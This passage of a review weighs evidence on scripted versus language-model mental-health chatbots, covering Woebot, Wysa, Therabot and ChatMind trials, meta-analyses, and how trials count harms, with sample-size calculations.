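Woebot shows that scripting a chatbot does not by itself make regulation affordable. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company announced in April 2025 that it would retire its non-prescription app on June 30. The company had also been developing a treatment for postpartum depression. The FDA designated that treatment a "breakthrough device" in 2021, which can speed up a review but is not an approval.

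Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed its closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), she also says that AI is advancing faster than the FDA can regulate it. The two explanations are connected because clinical evidence for a scripted product takes years to collect, and by then users may expect the freer conversation of a language model, for which the FDA has no settled rules.

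Darcy has an obvious interest in blaming the regulator, and other pressures probably contributed. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework* attributes the closure to growing regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for generative systems. Neither explanation suggests that Woebot's scripts were unsafe or ineffective.

Wysa kept its product going and added generative AI. Its page "Generative AI additional notices" describes the design as a "deterministic framework" around generative AI, which could mean several quite different systems. Code might choose each step while a model writes the reply, in which case a clinician could read the plan but only a sample of the messages. Or the model might only interpret the user's message and select a sentence written by Wysa's staff, which would let a clinician read everything the chatbot might send. A hospital considering such a product should ask which parts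 of the conversation are deterministic, and whether they include the questions about risk and the response to a crisis.

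## What trials with users show

The most direct test of whether a state machine helps patients would randomly assign people to the same language model with or without one. Elahimanesh and colleagues ran the closest trial to this, in which 66 Farsi speakers each used one of three chatbots for eight days. All three ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Twelve enforced steps or a single prompt

Two of the chatbots taught the Self-Attachment Technique, a self-help therapy in which people imagine a caring bond between their adult self and their childhood self. The technique has 27 exercises and draws on attachment theory, which links how adults handle emotions to their early bonds with caregivers. In one version, code took users through 12 steps.

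| Phase | Steps | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Greet the user; ask about emotions; label the mood positive or negative | At least two user messages about emotions |
| Exploration | Ask what caused a negative mood; let the user talk freely | At least two messages about the cause, and at least four in free conversation |
| Intervention | Ask whether the user wants an exercise; suggest one; explain it; ask for feedback; offer another | A refusal leads to the closing phase |
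| Conclusion | Thank the user; end the session | The program saves a summary |

Suppose a user writes that she feels low. The chatbot asks about her feelings until she has sent two messages and the model judge classifies her answers as sufficient. The chatbot then labels her mood negative and asks what happened. If she wants to talk it through, it starts the free conversation before proposing an exercise. A user in a good mood skips the exploration phase.

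The single-prompt version had the same instructions and exercises but did not enforce their order, and the unguided version had no therapy content. Participants did not know which version they had, and they rated it from 1 to 5 at the end.

| Measure | Enforced steps | Single prompt | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
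| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Memory of past conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Off-topic replies (lower is better) | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Chatbot messages per person | 20.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Characters per chatbot message | 230 | 409 | 635 |
| Characters per user message | 29 | 39 | 43 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant (P = .0018). The trial compared seven ratings in its main table, which raises the chance of a false positive, but this result would remain significant after a strict correction for seven comparisons (0.0018 × 7 ≈ 0.013). The single-prompt and unguided versions scored about the same, so the therapy content alone did not make the conversation feel more natural.

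Empathy was highest in the unguided version, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues also found, in tests with GPT-4o, that a script made little difference to empathy.

The off-topic scores are this trial's closest measure of whether a chatbot keeps to its task. The scores were better with enforced steps, but they are users' impressions, and nobody counted the off-topic replies in the transcripts. The question also means something different for the unguided version, which had no therapy task to stray from.

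The trial was too small to settle this point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two groups, when individual scores have a standard deviation (typical spread) of s, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (s / Δ)²

The published results imply a standard deviation of about 1.13 for off-topic replies, and the enforced-steps and single-prompt versions differed by 0.58. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 60 people per group, nearly three times as many as the trial had.

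### What made the structured version feel natural

People may have found the version with enforced steps more natural because it talked in short turns. It sent more messages than the other versions, but they were much shorter, and in total it wrote about 4,800 characters to each person, a fifth less than the single-prompt version. The nurses in Lee and colleagues' study criticized the catheter chatbot for its extra turns, but a patient who wants a phone number probably has different preferences from a person who wants to talk about an argument.

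If short turns were the main cause, a designer might get some of the same benefit by telling an ordinary chatbot to write less and ask one question at a time. The trial did not test this.

It also can't separate the effect of the enforced steps from that of memory. After every three messages, the structured version updated a summary of the user's feelings, preferences and personal history, which it could use at any step and in later sessions. The two therapy versions also chose exercises differently. The single-prompt version followed a fixed schedule, while the structured version filtered the exercises by the user's day and stage in the programme, then had a model pick the one that best suited the user's current mood and adapt it to them.

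Elahimanesh and colleagues conclude that their trial "isolated structural effects", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that it couldn't, because the design bundled several changes together. They explain that the agents handling different steps need a shared memory to pass on what they have learned. But they could have given the single-prompt version the same summaries and the same method of choosing exercises. If its naturalness score had then risen from about 3 to about 4, memory or personalisation would have been the more likely cause of the difference between the versions, rather than the steps, which would have been the more likely cause if the score had barely changed.

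The trial did not assess clinical outcomes. The researchers asked about sadness, anxiety, worry and loss of pleasure only at the start, to check that the groups were similar. The participants were volunteers from the general population, and 94% had a university degree. They also used the chatbots very little. A user in a low mood needs about nine messages to get through the steps, so 21 chatbot messages per person amount to about two full sessions in eight days.

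### A therapy chatbot compared with ChatGPT

Another trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), did measure symptoms. It compared ChatMind, a purpose-built app, with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. ChatMind follows solution-focused brief therapy, which spends little time on the causes of a problem and helps people find a small step that would improve things. Each session identifies the problem and the person's expectations, then works towards such a step.

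The trial included 147 English-speaking adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. The two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. People in the ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. The researchers recruited participants between November 2024 and February 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o and switched to GPT-4o-mini after a certain number of messages.

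The main measure of depression was the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. The last two rows of the table show how much more each group's symptoms fell than the control group's.

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44 | 60 | 43 |
| Completed all nine sessions | 17 | 38 | n/a |
| Dropped out, according to the paper's table | 29 | 28 | 19 |
| Dropped out, according to its text | 16 | 24 | 15 |
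| Extra fall in depression (PHQ-9 points) | 2.67 | 2.47 | n/a |
| Extra fall in anxiety (GAD-7 points, not significant) | 1.98 | 1.41 | n/a |

Both chatbots reduced depression significantly more than no chatbot did. The effect size (the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores) was 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. However, neither chatbot lowered scores by the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters clinically.

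ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by 0.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, so either could be moderately better. Among people who followed the programme as intended, ChatGPT did slightly better.

The missing data make even these estimates uncertain. The paper's table lists 76 dropouts, with by far the highest share in the ChatMind group, but its text implies 55, spread almost evenly across the groups. The paper's statistical test for uneven dropout matches the table. If the table is right, only 15 of the 44 people assigned to ChatMind stayed to the end.

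Neither the small difference in symptoms nor the lack of a larger one can be attributed to conversation structure, because ChatMind and ChatGPT were different products with different instructions, screens and sign-up procedures. The paper describes ChatMind as using "prompt engineering and specialized architecture", which could mean anything from a long prompt to a state machine. Isolating the effect of structure would have required a second version of ChatMind with the same model, content and screen but no fixed session plan.

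The structure may also have put people off. Kuta and colleagues suggest that the fixed format was less engaging than ChatGPT's free conversation and may have become repetitive. But people needed a promotional code to open ChatMind, which could also explain why fewer of them finished. The two completion rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted the ChatMind sessions that people started but relied on people in the ChatGPT group to confirm their own sessions.

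### Trials of scripted chatbots

The best-known trial of a scripted chatbot is much older. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks with Woebot or to an electronic book about depression. Woebot followed a decision tree and used language processing at certain points to interpret typed messages. Darcy is Woebot's founder.

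After two to three weeks, the average PHQ-9 depression score was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the book group, an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Students checked in with Woebot about 12 times in the two weeks, and they were more satisfied than the book group. Their most common complaint was that Woebot could not process some answers, including unexpected ones, and four students mentioned conversations that looped.

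The dropout rate was 9% in the Woebot group and 31% in the book group. The researchers used statistical estimates for the missing data, which can mislead if the students who left were doing unusually well or badly.

A larger trial in Hong Kong found much less. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, recruited 285 adults in early 2023. Over ten days, half used ten short scripted chatbots on subjects such as stress, anger and loneliness, choosing their answers from prepared options. The other half were on a waiting list.

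The paper's summary reports a significant improvement in depression, but its effect size of 0.26 compares the chatbot group with its own starting scores. At ten days, the chatbot and waiting-list groups differed by only half a point on the PHQ-9, an effect size of 0.09 that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot increased people's knowledge of mental health and their intention to use online self-help, but neither advantage over the waiting list lasted until the final survey.

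On average, people completed 6.8 of the ten chatbots. Those who joined after the researchers added daily email reminders completed 7.9, compared with 5.1 for those who joined earlier. The researchers did not assign the reminders at random, but the gap is large enough to make engagement a poor basis for comparing chatbots from different trials, because a chatbot may look more engaging only because its makers send more reminders.

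Trials often find some benefit for depression but little for anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term improvement in depression but mixed results for anxiety. Tess, a chatbot that talks with students by text message, was an exception, as its users reported less depression and less anxiety.

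### Therabot and its supervisors

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is the main example of open generation in a clinical trial. Its developers trained it on dialogues they wrote to reflect good psychotherapy practice, and it responds to whatever the user wants to discuss. A separate safeguard checks for signs of high risk, such as suicidal thoughts, and if it finds any, shows a button that contacts emergency services or a crisis line.

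*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues) studied 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 received Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, then left them to start conversations themselves for another four.

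On average, symptoms fell by 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. As with the Hong Kong trial's headline figure, these percentages describe change within the chatbot group, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But Heinz and colleagues found that symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list for all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks.

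The 95% of participants who tried Therabot sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. The trial had no comparison group treated by human therapists, so the researchers' statement that the results match outpatient therapy relies on other studies.

Human supervision was part of the treatment. Staff checked the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. The trial therefore shows what open generation can do under professional supervision. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative chatbot was ready to work fully on its own in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot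 Trial* (2026) repeats the warning that such systems can become dangerous to people in crisis without clinician oversight.

About 100 people sent Therabot 260 messages each, or some 26,000 in total, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. The generative version of Woebot broke none of its rules in a sample of 2,207 replies. At Therabot's error rate, a sample of that size would contain no errors about a third of the time (0.9995²²⁰⁷ ≈ 0.33), so this result is weak evidence that Woebot's guardrails made it safer than Therabot.

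### Why meta-analyses don't settle the question

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many trials into an average. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare scripted chatbots with ones based on language models. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 trials of generative chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) covers chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy. In the table, positive numbers mean symptoms improved more with the chatbot, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

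| Review and type of chatbot | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, scripted | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues, language model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Zhang and colleagues, generative | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

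In the review by Du and colleagues, language models have a larger average effect on depression than scripted chatbots, but only the scripted chatbots' effect is statistically significant, because their average comes from eight trials and the language models' from three. When the researchers compared the two types directly, they found no significant difference for either depression or anxiety.

Summaries of this result can be misleading. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and described this one as finding scripted chatbots "more effective". It also cites a review in which scripted chatbots significantly reduced anxiety (estimated effect 0.35) and AI chatbots did not (0.20). But a significant effect and a non-significant one may differ very little. If the two estimates are independent, the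 confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.16 to 0.46, so the two types could be equally effective.

More trials would narrow these intervals, but they would not remove a more basic problem. Each effect size compares a chatbot with that trial's own control group. Let S and L be the average improvement with a scripted and a language-model chatbot, and let C₁ and C₂ be the improvement in their control groups. The difference between the two trials' effects is

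(S − C₁) − (L − C₂) = (S − L) − (C₁ − C₂)

Effect sizes from separate trials show the difference between scripted chatbots and language models only if the control groups improved equally, and they often don't. In the review by Du and colleagues, three of the five language-model trials on anxiety compared the chatbot with care from a human, while most trials of scripted chatbots used a book or no treatment. Woebot in 2017 and ChatGPT in the ChatMind trial both had an effect size of 0.44 on depression. Woebot's control group received a book, which may have helped, while ChatGPT's received nothing, so the equal effect sizes don't show that a 2017 decision tree and GPT-4o work equally well.

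The trials also recruited different kinds of people. Therabot's users had a diagnosis or were at high risk of an eating disorder, while many other trials recruited healthy volunteers, who have less room to improve. The trials that Zhang and colleagues combined include patients awaiting knee surgery and students nervous about speaking English. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar trial would probably fall, reflects this variety. It runs from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to a very large benefit.

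They also found that chatbots designed mainly for social or emotional support had larger effects than those that helped with specific tasks. This is weak evidence against using code to control the steps of a therapy session, because their "task-oriented" group mixes therapy exercises with information about operations.

Reviews also label chatbots inconsistently. One review cited by Tieu and colleagues classes Woebot as AI-driven, and another classes it as "retrieval-based", a term these reviews use for chatbots that choose from prewritten replies. Zhang and colleagues count hybrid systems as generative, so a chatbot with a fixed plan can raise or lower the average for open generation. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found that retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. Scripted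 chatbots had a smaller effect, and the result for generative ones was too uncertain to be significant. This ranking is relevant to designers who want a model to interpret messages and humans to write the replies, but it rests on the same kind of indirect comparison.

Finally, none of these averages can describe the strongest models of late 2026, because the reviews cover older ones. Zhang and colleagues finished searching in March 2025 and included chatbots built on neural networks that predate ChatGPT. Du and colleagues finished in July 2025. Combining more reviews adds less evidence than it seems to, because they reuse the same trials. The 14 reviews in Tieu and colleagues' study cite 107 different trials a total of 195 times.

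Randomly assigning people to the two designs within one trial avoids these problems. The Woebot comparison randomly assigned people to scripted or generated replies, but it mainly measured users' experience and safety rather than symptoms.

### How trials count harms

In medical research, an adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant's health during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Chatbot trials use this idea very loosely.

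| Trial | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Attachment Technique | No published count | n/a |
| Woebot, 2017 | No published count | n/a |
| Hong Kong scripted chatbots | Problems that participants chose to report | No serious events |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | "Safety incidents or adverse events", with no definition | None |
| Therabot | Staff interventions for safety; corrected replies | 15 and 13 |

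Therabot's staff looked harder for problems than any others in this table, which may be why it looks the most dangerous. They could read what people wrote to the chatbot, but people on the waiting list had no chatbot to write to, and some of them probably had suicidal thoughts that nobody saw. The 15 interventions therefore don't show that Therabot made anyone worse, and they may include cases in which it revealed a danger.

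Relying on participants to report problems can instead miss harm, because people who feel worse after using a chatbot may stop answering. In the Hong Kong trial, 38 of the 140 people in the chatbot group and 13 of the 145 on the waiting list had dropped out by the final survey, and the researchers did not ask why. Those who dropped out had started with more severe depression and anxiety than those who stayed.

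The trials are also too small to find rare harms. With no events among the 44 people assigned to ChatMind, the true rate could be as high as 6.6%, by the same calculation as for Woebot's replies. For the 28 people who, according to the paper's text, completed the final survey, the limit is about 10%. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, researchers need to follow 2,995 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

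One case would not show that the chatbot was responsible, because people with depression sometimes get worse without any treatment. To find out whether a state machine prevents harm, researchers would have to compare the rates in two groups. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

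| Rate of harm without a state machine | Rate with one | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | About 23,500 |

A trial of ordinary size could therefore study common harms, such as a clear rise in depression scores, if the researchers defined the rise in advance and followed up people who stopped using the chatbot. It could also count events that come before a harm, such as a skipped question about suicidal thoughts or a crisis message that received an ordinary reply. Such events are probably more frequent than injuries or deaths, and they can be counted from the transcripts of everyone who used the chatbot, including people who never complete the final survey.

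A trial to measure the rarest harms would have to take place inside a service that already has many users. CLARITY's larger pilot covered 55,856 dialogues, so a platform of that size could randomly assign enough people to the same model with or without enforced steps. The operators would then have to find out what happened to those people, for example from hospital records.
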